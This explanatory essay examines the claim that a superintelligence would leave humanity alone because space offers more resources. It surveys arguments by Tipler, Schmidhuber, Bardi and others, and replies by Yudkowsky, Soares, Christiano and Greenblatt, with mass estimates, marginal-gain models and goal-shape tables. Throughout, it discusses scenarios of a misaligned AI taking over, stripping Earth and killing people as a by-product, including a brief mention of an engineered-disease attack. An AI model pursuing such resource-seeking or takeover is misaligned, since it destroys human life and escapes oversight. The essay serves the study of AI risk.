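# Would a superintelligence leave Earth for the resources of space?

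## The argument and the people who make it

The departure argument is the claim that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because space holds far more resources than Earth. Its proponents are responding to the warning that an AI much more capable than humans might wipe out humanity, without wishing to harm anyone, by using the planet for its own purposes. They reply that an AI able to overpower humanity could also build rockets and factories, and would find more sunlight, metal and room in space than Earth could supply.

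Much of the warning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it arrives this decade. The subject received wide news coverage in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports both statements and a poll of about 2,300 people in which 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival.

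Franzen, a technology journalist, does not share the fear. He expects that an AI powerful enough to end the human race would also be intelligent enough to value it. The departure argument does not depend on the AI's good will, as his does, so it can appeal even to people who accept that an AI might turn out cold or strange.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including science, engineering and strategy. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

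Misalignment is possible because developers train an AI rather than writing goals into it directly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how developers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts repeatedly until the outputs are good. The procedure checks behavior, and quite different inner goals can produce the same good behavior during training. The summary compares this with human appetite. Evolution favored ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.

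An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether humans survive. It is the hard case for anyone who hopes to show that humans would be safe, because the explanation can't rely on the AI being kind. Takeover means AI systems gaining effectively all power over the future, against human wishes.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. A stamp collector wants stamps as a final goal and money as an instrumental one. Energy and matter are useful for almost any final goal, since computing, building and traveling all use them up. Both sides of the debate therefore think they can predict, without knowing a superintelligence's final goals, that it would seek resources.

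### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earth holds a tiny share of the matter and energy within reach.
2. Space holds far more of both, and it suits machines better than it suits humans.
3. An agent drawn to the larger stock leaves the smaller one.
4. A superintelligence will therefore leave humans alone.

Step 1 is easy to check for sunlight. The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance of 150 million kilometers its light covers a sphere of that radius. Earth blocks a disk with a radius of 6,400 kilometers. Dividing the disk's area by the sphere's gives (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

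Earth is a negligible source of energy but a large source of rock and metal. Proponents like to quote the figure that Earth makes up about 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, but nearly all of that mass is the Sun. Earth has about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets, and about half the mass of the four rocky ones.

Step 2 also has good support. Machines need no air, food or warmth, and a solar panel in space loses no sunlight to night or clouds. The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi gives figures in *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay he signed "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. He writes that a panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives a constant 1,360 watts per square meter, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He also notes that waste heat is hard to shed in a vacuum and that radiation damages circuits, but he thinks engineers can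 manage both problems.

Most of the disagreement is over steps 3 and 4. In step 3, Earth and space are alternatives, but a superintelligence that can build as many machines as it likes may not have to choose between them. Step 4 depends on the AI doing humans no harm, either as it leaves or from where it ends up.

"Leaving humans alone" also covers three different claims. The first is that the AI goes away and Earth stops mattering to it. The second is that the AI stays in the solar system, and may even keep some sites on Earth, but would lose more than it gained by taking the rest. The third is that the AI would gain something by taking Earth, but so little that even a slight reason to spare the planet would be enough. The first two claims, if they are right, apply to an AI that is indifferent to humans. The third needs an AI that cares a little about humans or expects some small benefit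 from keeping them.

### Outright departure

The idea of machine industry moving into space is older than the argument, and it was not reassuring at first. In a 1990s forecast kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined companies sending small "seed colonies" of robots off the planet to manufacture goods and do hazardous research. One company then goes bankrupt and abandons its research division in space, which becomes what Moravec calls "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The people on Earth, by then a pampered retirement community, face a big problem, and the machines convert all the local materials into more machines, so step 4 of the argument fails even though the AI has gone to space.

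Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, drew the opposite conclusion in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015). He argues that humans live in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs have the whole universe to expand into, so the two have nothing to fight about: "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back." He compares this to humans originating in the East African Rift Valley, which almost all of them left, and asks who wants to go back. The comparison supports his conclusion poorly, because humans spread out from East Africa without vacating it, and far more people live there today than when the migrations began. Tipler also remarks in passing that AIs might colonize the Moon and Mars or "take the planets apart", but he doesn't explain why they would spare Earth. His confidence rests partly on his beliefs that violence declines as science advances and that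 AIs will come into being with a peaceful scientific temper.

The essay that most directly addresses the fear of extinction is "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias" (2015), by the Croatian technology entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic. Svedic objects that people imagine a superintelligence wanting what humans want. He argues that species come into conflict when they compete for the same resources, and that a machine would need different ones: cold places for cooling, vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for power. A journey of a few hundred years to another star would be no hardship for something that does not die. He expects it to leave early for places that suit it. But his list of suitable places includes deserts and the ocean depths as well as deep space, so such an AI might well expand into space and still occupy parts of Earth.

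The best-known person on this side is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI. At the WIRED2016 conference, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and expansion across the galaxy a few million years later. The headline of Futurism's report on the talk, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, wrongly applies the earlier date to the galaxy. Schmidhuber added that humans would not play a big role in space, "but that's ok".

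Schmidhuber gave the reasoning in June 2017, in a keynote at the opening session of the AI for Good Global Summit. He said AIs will realize that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere" and will go and get the rest. This time he estimated that they would need only a few hundred thousand years to spread through the galaxy, because they could travel by radio at the speed of light. He also told his audience that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and invited them to find beauty in that. The account of the keynote reprinted in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) covers steps 1 and 2 and the predicted expansion but not step 4, so people who cite it as reassurance have to supply that step themselves.

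Elsewhere Schmidhuber predicts that AI scientists will be "super interested" in the civilization they came from. That would give an AI some motive to keep humans in existence, but also to pay close attention to them, which fits poorly with leaving Earth and never looking back.

### Not worth the trouble

Other writers expect the AI to stay closer to Earth but argue that Earth's resources aren't worth fighting over. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It predicts that the human and AI economies will separate until they barely interact, with the AI on orbital platforms, on converted asteroids and in deep-ocean installations. Human descendants might feel that superintelligence "never happened". In the comments, the post's author predicts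 peace on the grounds that a conflict over Earth would use far more resources than getting the same materials elsewhere, and compares such a conflict to people on a beach fighting over a grain of sand.

Readers objected, and the author conceded a lot. One pointed out that an AI that starts on Earth can get things there more easily. Another thought the AI was at least as likely to blot out the Sun for a year or ten while still working out that it had better options. The author agreed that separation describes a possible end state and that getting there "would be extremely dangerous". The author also named conditions under which the whole model fails, such as an AI running short of resources before it has developed alternatives. Humans, the author wrote, need only be slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time", which is a much weaker claim than that they would be left alone.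 The author ultimately recommends that nobody build a superintelligence.

Bardi reaches a similar picture through ecology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one died out. The experiment illustrates the rule that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. By that rule AIs would push humans out, since both need land, humans for crops and AIs for solar panels, and at the extreme the panels would cover the planet. Bardi argues that the two could coexist by living in different places, as trees and grass do on a mountain, where grass above the treeline doesn't compete with trees for light. If panels do best in space and in deserts, AIs will concentrate there, and humans can keep the cloudier and colder regions.

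Bardi does not expect AIs to leave humans entirely in peace. They would still need copper, tin, gallium and much else, and he expects them to mine whatever humanity has not already dug up. People would be "mined out", leaving them fewer in number, recycling the ruins of the old civilization, and perhaps back to farming. His comparison with trees is also incomplete, because trees cannot grow above the treeline, while solar panels do work in Germany, only less well. Bardi can explain why AIs would not eventually use the poorer sites only by adding that the minerals for making panels are scarce.

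The bluntest recent statement of the argument is Kornetzke's *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026), dated September 13, in the middle of that month's alarm. Kornetzke shares the general worry about AI, but he asks why a machine would run unbounded risks fighting eight billion people over "one inhabited rock" when nearly everything else in reach is empty. His best point is that people who credit a superintelligence with undreamed-of ways of defeating humanity should also credit it with undreamed-of ways of avoiding the fight, such as deterrence, negotiation, or new physics that opens up somewhere else to go.

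Anyone who argues that an AI would cause human extinction does have to explain why it would choose that option out of so many. But Kornetzke's argument has a consistency problem too. He supposes a machine capable of overpowering humanity, and eight billion people would pose little risk to such a machine. The more capable the AI, the more easily it could take Earth, so this version of the argument is most persuasive for an AI that humans could still hurt.

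The economics blogger Noah Smith wants people to arrange the separation, whereas on Tipler's account they can simply wait for it. In a December 2025 post, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), Smith proposes developing space faster so that humans and AIs compete less for the same scarce resources. Space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to humans, and Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centers there. Smith offers faster space development in addition to another idea of his, that an AI able to rewrite its own desires could make itself content with little and would have no use for infinite land or energy.

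### The replies

The main replies come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky answered the argument as early as 2015, when a journalist asked him about Svedic's essay. He said that if an AI always prefers a little more of what it wants, and Earth can be turned into a little more, the AI will use Earth regardless of what it has elsewhere. Earth therefore does not have to be an especially good source of anything.

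In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued against step 3 that the AI need not choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because "it can just harvest both". He limited the claim to an AI that is truly indifferent to humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) wrote that the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because space has more resources had become standard among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He compared counting on Earth's smallness to counting on a man with $170 billion to hand over $77. He also complained that his opponents switch between two arguments: when shown that size alone protects nobody, they say that AIs will love humans like parents, and when asked why AIs would do that, they say that the solar system is large.

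Both men return to the question in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website lists "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions answered in chapter 5, *Its Favorite Things*. They argue that an AI grown by present methods will end up with preferences that nobody chose and will direct resources to them. In their view, humans will hardly ever be the most efficient means to whatever it prefers, whether as workers, trading partners or pets, and leaving them alone means passing up something the AI could use. AI Frontiers reports that the book illustrates how this could happen without malice by comparing humans to orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even though most people wish them well.

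Someone who thinks a superintelligence would leave can answer that humans clear forests because they have no other planet to farm, whereas a superintelligence would have one. The comparison still shows that those who are indifferent to others, or even wish them mildly well, can ruin them. But orangutans still exist, partly because some people care enough to protect them, and the remaining version of the argument starts from that fact.

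### Cheap to spare

This version took shape partly as a criticism of Soares. In a long comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, asked him to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano's own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, he argued, the AI's desire for resources would hardly affect the outcome, and "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". Human societies spend larger shares than that on protecting nature and on honoring gods that few people believe in. But a tiny preference against humans would also be decisive, and Christiano counts dislike of humans among the ways things could go wrong.

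Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, defends much the same position in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so "extremely small amounts of motivation" could be enough to stop that expansion from killing most of them. The AI might have that motivation itself, or another party might be willing to reward it for sparing humans.

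Greenblatt nonetheless holds that an AI with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industry. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and disagrees with Tipler, about what an indifferent AI would do. He and Christiano question how likely complete indifference is, though Greenblatt still expects a takeover to kill a great many people in other ways.

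Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this version in an online supplement to their fifth chapter, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They observe that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, which is very little for an AI that can harvest a star, but the AI would have to prefer that use of the power to every other use it could find. They also deny that the sacrifice is as small as it looks, since the AI starts out on Earth and any delay in using the planet would slow it down.

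Christiano finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence would not care about humans at all. He argues that preferences form messily and that there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilization that made it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. In his reply to Christiano, he granted that an AI might well end up caring a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity to its own taste, and he counts that as killing the existing people.

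## Why a small share can still be worth taking

Something can be a tiny share of a total and still be worth having. Step 3 of the departure argument is that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach. For an indifferent AI, that conclusion does not follow even where Earth's share is tiny, and by some measures the share is far from tiny.

### Tiny compared with what?

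Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, collected current estimates for everything that orbits the Sun. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, measured the asteroid belt by its gravitational pull on the planets, using more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft. Their figures give this comparison:

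| Compared with | Mass, in Earths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solar system, Sun included | about 333,500 | Earth is 3 parts in a million |
| Everything except the Sun | about 462 | Earth is 0.2 percent |
| The four rocky planets, Earth included | 1.98 | Earth is 50.5 percent |
| The asteroid belt | 0.0004 | Earth is about 2,500 times heavier |

The total without the Sun is uncertain because nobody has directly observed the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets. Menichella gives a 90 percent range of 449 to 642 Earths for that total. He also gives the rocky planets a combined mass of 2.07 Earths, but the four masses he lists add up to 1.98, as do those in a University of Rochester table. Earth has about half of the rocky planets' mass either way.

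Earth has only about 3 parts in a million of the solar system's mass, as proponents say. But nearly all the rest is in the Sun, which is hot gas, and most of what remains is in Jupiter and Saturn, which are largely hydrogen and helium and have strong gravity. A superintelligence might eventually learn to mine all three, but Earth is the largest single supply in the inner solar system of the rock and metal that machines are made of.

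The asteroid belt is the usual destination in stories about an AI leaving Earth, but it contains much less material than Earth does. Even the Moon has about thirty times the belt's mass. The belt's advantage is that its material is easier to reach. Asteroids have weak gravity, and a machine can dig to the middle of a small one, while most of Earth's metal is thousands of kilometers down in the core. But Earth's crust alone, about half a percent of the planet's mass, has more than ten times the mass of the whole belt.

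### Yield against cost

What an agent would do with Earth depends on the marginal gain, which is what one more unit of a resource adds, rather than on any of these proportions. An indifferent agent uses a resource whenever it yields more than the agent gives up to get it, including what the same machines could have produced elsewhere. Suppose a deposit yields 5 units of something an AI wants, and the AI gives up 3 units to dig it out. The AI gains 2 units by digging, whether it already owns ten units or ten trillion.

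In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies this rule to living things. He thinks an indifferent AI would compare the energy in the biosphere with the energy needed to extract it, not with the energy in the Sun. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives rough figures. A square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square meter holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or about ten days' worth of that sunlight.

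The biomass on all of Earth's land, about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, holds 1.5 × 10²² joules. Humanity would take about 25 years to use that much energy at its present rate, while the Sun gives it off in about 40 millionths of a second. Burning the biomass would therefore add a lot to the energy supply of an AI with an industry the size of today's, but very little to that of an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors. Even the second AI would gain energy, though, as long as gathering the biomass took less energy than burning it released.

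Gravity is the most obvious obstacle to using Earth's material in space. A kilogram must reach 11.2 kilometers per second to escape Earth, which takes about 63 million joules. If that kilogram of rock became a tenth of a square meter of solar panel in space, receiving 1,360 watts of sunlight per square meter and converting a fifth of it to electricity, the panel would generate that much energy in about a month. Rockets waste most of their energy and manufacturing needs more, so the real time would be several times longer, but a panel can work for decades. An AI could also use much of the material on Earth, without launching it.

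Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of the rule in a simple mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the state of each one. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the scores, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score. "Cheap lunch" is their term for a course of action in one region that may need resources at first but always returns them, and at some point produces more. Their example is building solar panels, which return the energy used to make them.

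Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and can gather resources there using only resources that its best plan leaves idle elsewhere. Then at least one best plan includes gathering them. If the extra resources also allow a better result than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes something from the region. This result extends to an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose by changing the region.

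They illustrate the proof with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s everywhere except in the region where humans live, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as the humans' region has bits, the agent burns all the humans' bits, or all but one. Adding a million more regions would make the humans' share far smaller, but it would make matters worse for them because the agent would have more 0s to spend energy on. The agent would have no use for the humans' bits only if it had nothing left to improve elsewhere, and whether an AI's goals can be fully met is a separate question.

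Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result against Tipler's argument. To establish that an indifferent AI would leave humans alone, Tipler would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. Larger supplies elsewhere are not enough to show this, even if computers are easier to cool and sunlight is easier to collect in space.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the result plausible but unsurprising, remarking that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He objects that the theorems give no reason to expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans. Someone has to decide how much weight the agent in the toy universe gives to the humans' region, and he thinks the agent's designers would naturally make that weight large. This is a good objection to anyone who offers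 the theorems as proof that AI will be dangerous, but it doesn't support the departure argument, which is supposed to hold even for an AI that doesn't care about humans.

A better defense accepts the rule but disputes the numbers. In the comments on *The Sun is big*, one reader argued that the benefit of taking humans apart for their atoms is very small, because other raw materials are almost perfect substitutes. The drawbacks include fighting people who resist, breaking whatever laws and norms are in force, and becoming known to other AIs as an agent that preys on others. The reader pointed out that even an action with small drawbacks isn't justified if its benefit is smaller.

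This is convincing as a claim about human bodies. Eight billion people weigh about half a billion tonnes, roughly one part in 12 trillion of Earth's mass, and an AI would have little reason to want that matter in particular. But people also need farmland, breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and an AI could destroy those by using the planet, even if it didn't want anyone's atoms. The AI would therefore compare what it would lose in a fight with what it would gain from the whole planet, which is far more than it would gain from human bodies. The more capable the AI, the less it would lose. Another reader in the same discussion described an AI that spreads an engineered disease around the world before anyone has symptoms, so that the fight never takes place. The first reader replied that technology would advance gradually and that people would have defenses by then.

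### Bernard Arnault's $77

The rich man in Yudkowsky's essay is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Yudkowsky imagines that a superintelligence has built a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that capture much of its light. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet, losing Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77. He could easily afford to give you $77, but you would be unwise to count on it.

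Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, 1.3 million times the $77 in the comparison. Someone who expected a man so rich to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. A reader also recalled that an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and answered this objection by noting that Gates gives to causes he has chosen but still won't give $77 to a stranger who asks for it.

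Arnault also has a reason to refuse that would not apply to a superintelligence. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, several times what he owns, so he has to turn nearly everyone down. A superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. The reader who raised this point thought Arnault probably would pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

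Another reader replied with a mock speech in which "GPT-100", a distant successor of today's models, asks why humans should come first. It argues that every earlier generation of AI could claim a planet too, and that humans did not set aside Africa for the other apes. But the other possible claimants may matter less than the speech suggests. As someone else in the discussion noted, humans already exist, so an AI has to decide what happens to them, whereas it can ignore countless other possible good causes.

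A related objection is that humans would be asking to keep what they have, not asking for a gift. Most people feel that taking $77 from someone is worse than declining to give it to them. To an agent without such feelings, the difference matters only because taking something requires effort and may meet resistance, while leaving it alone usually involves neither. This gives humans some protection if the AI would find Earth troublesome to take. It gives them very little if the AI would have to plan its collectors around Earth to avoid shading it, because sparing the planet would then require the extra effort.

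Yudkowsky replies that he never meant to say Arnault does no good in the world. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky argues that this depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his $170 billion. Someone far poorer could also buy a $77 Lego set if he wanted one. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live would not need a large solar system, because it could feed everyone on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

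Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that size alone protects humans. The critics' examples all involve a motive, such as sympathy, respect for ownership or a wish to prevent an extinction, and an indifferent AI has none of these. But Yudkowsky understates how much wealth matters if an AI has any motive to spare Earth. An AI willing to give up one part in a million of its resources to spare Earth would do so if that took one part in two billion, but not if it took half. The analogy also can't show that a superintelligence would refuse to spare Earth.

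### Taking both

An AI can go to space without leaving Earth, because software moves by copying. If an AI sends itself to the asteroid belt by radio, the original program keeps running on Earth unless something deletes it, and deleting it would give up the use of working computers. An AI might have some reason not to leave a copy behind, such as fear that the copy would become a rival, but the attractions of space alone aren't such a reason. The departure argument sounds persuasive partly because the word "leave" suggests a person moving from Boston to Denver, who is then no longer in Boston.

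This is the basis of Soares's reply that the AI "can just harvest both". In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky make the same point about people, who keep the territory they have and also move into chimpanzee habitat. An AI could mine Earth and travel to other stars at the same time, and Earth's materials would be the closest. The reply also weakens the claim that other raw materials are almost perfect substitutes for Earth's, because an AI that wants both would still have a reason to take Earth's.

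An AI would have to choose between Earth and space only if it had few machines. Each machine it used on Earth would then be unavailable for a better site, and a poor site might not yield enough to make up for that. People who expect a superintelligence to ignore Earth might well cite nineteenth-century New England, where farmers gave up large areas of stony land as better land opened farther west and jobs opened in the cities, and forest grew back over the fields.

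A small example shows how long such a reprieve would last. Suppose an AI can put factories at two sites.

- The rich site has room for 1,000 factories, and each produces 10 units a year after costs.
- The poor site has room for 5, and each produces 1 unit a year after costs.

The poor site could supply at most 5 units, or one part in 2,000 of the rich site's 10,000. The AI starts with 10 factories, and its industry doubles in size each year.

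| Year | Factories it could have | Room left at the rich site | Most that one more factory can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 10 units, at the rich site |
| 3 | 80 | 920 | 10 units, at the rich site |
| 6 | 640 | 360 | 10 units, at the rich site |
| 7 | 1,280 | 0 | 1 unit, at the poor site |

For the first six years, a factory at the poor site would produce 9 fewer units a year than one at the rich site, so the AI doesn't put any there. During the seventh year the rich site fills up. Another factory would now produce 1 unit a year at the poor site and nothing at the rich one, so the AI uses the poor site too, provided that a factory there eventually replaces the resources used to build it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, the poor site offered a cheap lunch all along, but taking it at first would have used factories that the AI's best plan needed at the rich site. Once the AI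 has spare capacity, it can take the cheap lunch without giving anything up.

Making the rich site larger delays expansion to the poor site by surprisingly little, because each doubling adds as many factories as already exist. The rich site fills after *D* × log₂(*R*/*n*), where *R* is the number of factories it can hold, *n* is the number at the start and *D* is the doubling time. If 10 factories double every year, a site with room for 1,000 fills in 6.6 years, and one with room for a billion fills in 26.6 years. The second site is a million times as large but takes only 20 years longer to fill.

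The example may understate an AI's reason to use Earth, because it makes Earth the poor site. An AI that starts on Earth, with its first factories already here, might find Earth the better site at first. But the example also assumes that the AI always has a use for more output and that the rich site has a fixed size, which may overstate the reason to use Earth. A defender of the departure argument could object that there is always another star, so the AI might never run out of better places.

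Distance makes exponential growth hard to sustain. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space an expanding industry can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 100 and year 200 of an expansion at nearly the speed of light, that volume grows eightfold. An industry that kept doubling every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, over the same period, so it would run out of room long before year 200.

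Machines in the solar system can't help much at a distant frontier either. Suppose a probe reaches a star 100 light-years away and begins copying itself from local rock, doubling once a year. A second machine that arrives ten years later finds 1,024 machines already at work and raises the number to 1,025, which hardly justifies the fuel used to send it. Because the machines there can build more of themselves, they can use little from home except information, which can be sent by radio.

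Once the first probes have gone, almost everything the AI has built near the Sun is most useful there. These machines can gather light, mine, compute, or build and launch more probes to places that none has reached. The number of other galaxies doesn't change this. When the AI chooses where to get material for its local industry, it is comparing Earth with the rest of the solar system, and Earth holds half the mass of the rocky planets. An AI could therefore send probes to a billion stars and still have a large industry near the Sun that needs material.

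### Mines, ants, pennies and parks

People on both sides of this debate draw comparisons with ordinary life, which are more useful if we ask what makes each one true.

A comparison with human mining favors Yudkowsky and Soares. Humans know that there is metal in the asteroid belt, and they still dig strip mines in Australia. Earth has about 2,500 times the belt's mass, although people sometimes claim that the belt holds more metal, but the comparison doesn't depend on this because people choose where to mine by cost rather than by the total amount available. The usual objection is that humans stay on Earth because space is deadly and expensive for them, and it would be neither for a superintelligence. That is fair, but a superintelligence would also find it easier than humans do to dig in Australia. It would have reason to leave the Australian ore alone only if mining it cost more than the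 ore was worth, and cheap access to space doesn't show that.

People who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone often compare humans to ants. People are far more powerful than ants, and ants are made of useful atoms, but nobody harvests them because there are better sources. This explains why an AI would not hunt people for their carbon. But people constantly destroy anthills when they plow fields and pour foundations, without giving the ants any thought, and they would destroy many more if anthills regularly sat on top of gold. Humans live on a planet's worth of rock and metal, among power stations and chip factories that an AI would find useful early on. Some ants do well around people because they are small enough to live in the gaps, but a human population needs farmland and a working climate.

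Most people walk past a penny on the sidewalk because their time is scarce. Someone who earns $30 an hour makes a penny every 1.2 seconds, which is less time than it takes to bend down, and can't hire a helper to pick up pennies for less than a penny each. To the owner of a Dyson swarm, Earth's share of the Sun's light would be proportionately much smaller than a penny, equivalent to about two thousandths of a cent out of a $50,000 salary. But an AI can make more workers by running more copies of itself and building more machines, and sending some to Earth doesn't take more resources just because the AI already has a lot. Human businesses that have automated a task already behave this way. Payment companies, for example, collect fractions of a cent on enormous numbers of transactions. Yudkowsky makes a related point about groups. Not everyone will pick up $20 from the street, but if a billion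 dollars is free for the taking, somebody will try.

The penny comparison would hold if a superintelligence had a scarce resource it could not multiply, such as the attention of a single central mind that had to approve every project. A superintelligence might be organized this way, but it would then have trouble running the industries around many stars that the departure argument predicts.

Nature reserves are the strongest comparison against the pessimists' view. In the comments on *The Sun is big*, a reader suggested that Earth probably makes up no more of the solar system's planetary mass than national parks do of Earth's land. Earth's share is in fact much smaller, at about 0.2 percent, while governments protect roughly a sixth of the world's land. Another reader doubted that the land in parks was worth much, and governments do often protect mountains and deserts that few people wanted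 to farm. But some American parks lie close to large cities, where developers would pay a great deal for the land. So people do give up real gains, and these are proportionally larger than what a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth.

However, parks exist because somebody wanted them and had the power to keep others out. Yellowstone was just as small a part of the continent before it became a park in 1872, and its size did not protect it. Soares makes the same point about horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, and which now survive mostly because some people like them. That protection can be weak. Chimpanzees and orangutans are endangered even though many people actively try to save them.

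## Which goals would claim both Earth and space

A superintelligence with plenty of machines could take Earth and space together, but it would do so only if its goal gave it a use for both. If the goal is unbounded, such as making as many paperclips as possible, more resources can always help a little. An AI can fully meet a bounded goal, such as making a hundred paperclips, and more resources don't help after that.

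### Four shapes of goal

Suppose an AI already controls everything that orbits the Sun except Earth, about 461 times Earth's mass, and can now add Earth. Let *x* be the amount of material it has, measured in Earths, and *V* the value it places on having that amount. *V* could take any of these shapes:

- **Linear:** *V* = *x*. Twice the metal makes twice the paperclips, and the AI values every paperclip equally.
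- **Logarithmic:** *V* = log₂ *x*. Each doubling of the AI's material adds the same value, so an extra Earth matters less the more the AI has. Economists often describe people's attitude to money this way.
- **Approaching a ceiling:** *V* keeps rising but never reaches 1. It may approach 1 slowly, as in *V* = *x*/(*x* + 1), or quickly, as in *V* = 1 − 2⁻ˣ. In both formulas the first Earth's worth of material takes the AI halfway.
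- **Strictly capped:** *V* = *x* up to 100 Earths, and *V* = 100 from there on.

| Goal | Value without Earth | Value that Earth adds | Greatest risk of losing half its material that the AI would accept to get Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 461 | 1 | about 1 in 230 |
| Logarithmic | 8.85 | 0.003 | about 1 in 320 |
| Slow approach to a ceiling | 0.998 | 0.000005 | about 1 in 460 |
| Fast approach to a ceiling | just under 1 | about 10⁻¹³⁹ | about 1 in 5 × 10⁶⁹ |
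| Strict cap | 100 | exactly 0 | none |

Earth is worth exactly nothing only under the strict cap. A goal whose value approaches a ceiling without reaching it still counts as unbounded here, because more material always serves it a little better.

If the gain is certain and the AI cares about nothing else, every uncapped goal leads it to take Earth whenever doing so yields more material than it uses up.

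The shape of the goal matters once the AI has something to lose. In the table's last column, the AI either gets Earth or fails and loses half of what it has. If the value an AI gets from resources approaches a ceiling slowly, it would accept about half as much risk as a linear AI. That is surprisingly close given how little Earth adds to its value, but losing half its material would also reduce that value very little. If the value approaches a ceiling quickly, the AI would accept practically no risk, and almost anything else it cared about would outweigh its interest in Earth.

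The size of the universe matters in a similar way. If the AI controlled a thousand solar systems, Earth would still add 1 to the linear AI's value. It would add a thousand times less than before for the logarithmic AI, and about a million times less for the AI whose value slowly approaches a ceiling. The departure argument is therefore strongest for goals with steeply diminishing returns. Its proponents often assume such a goal without saying so, perhaps because people get less out of each extra dollar. A goal of making paperclips doesn't have diminishing returns of this kind, because each extra tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as the last.

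### Why a capped goal can still call for more

An AI may keep gathering resources even if its goal has a strict cap. The cap limits how good an outcome can be, but an AI is rarely certain of getting the outcome it wants, and more resources can make success more likely.

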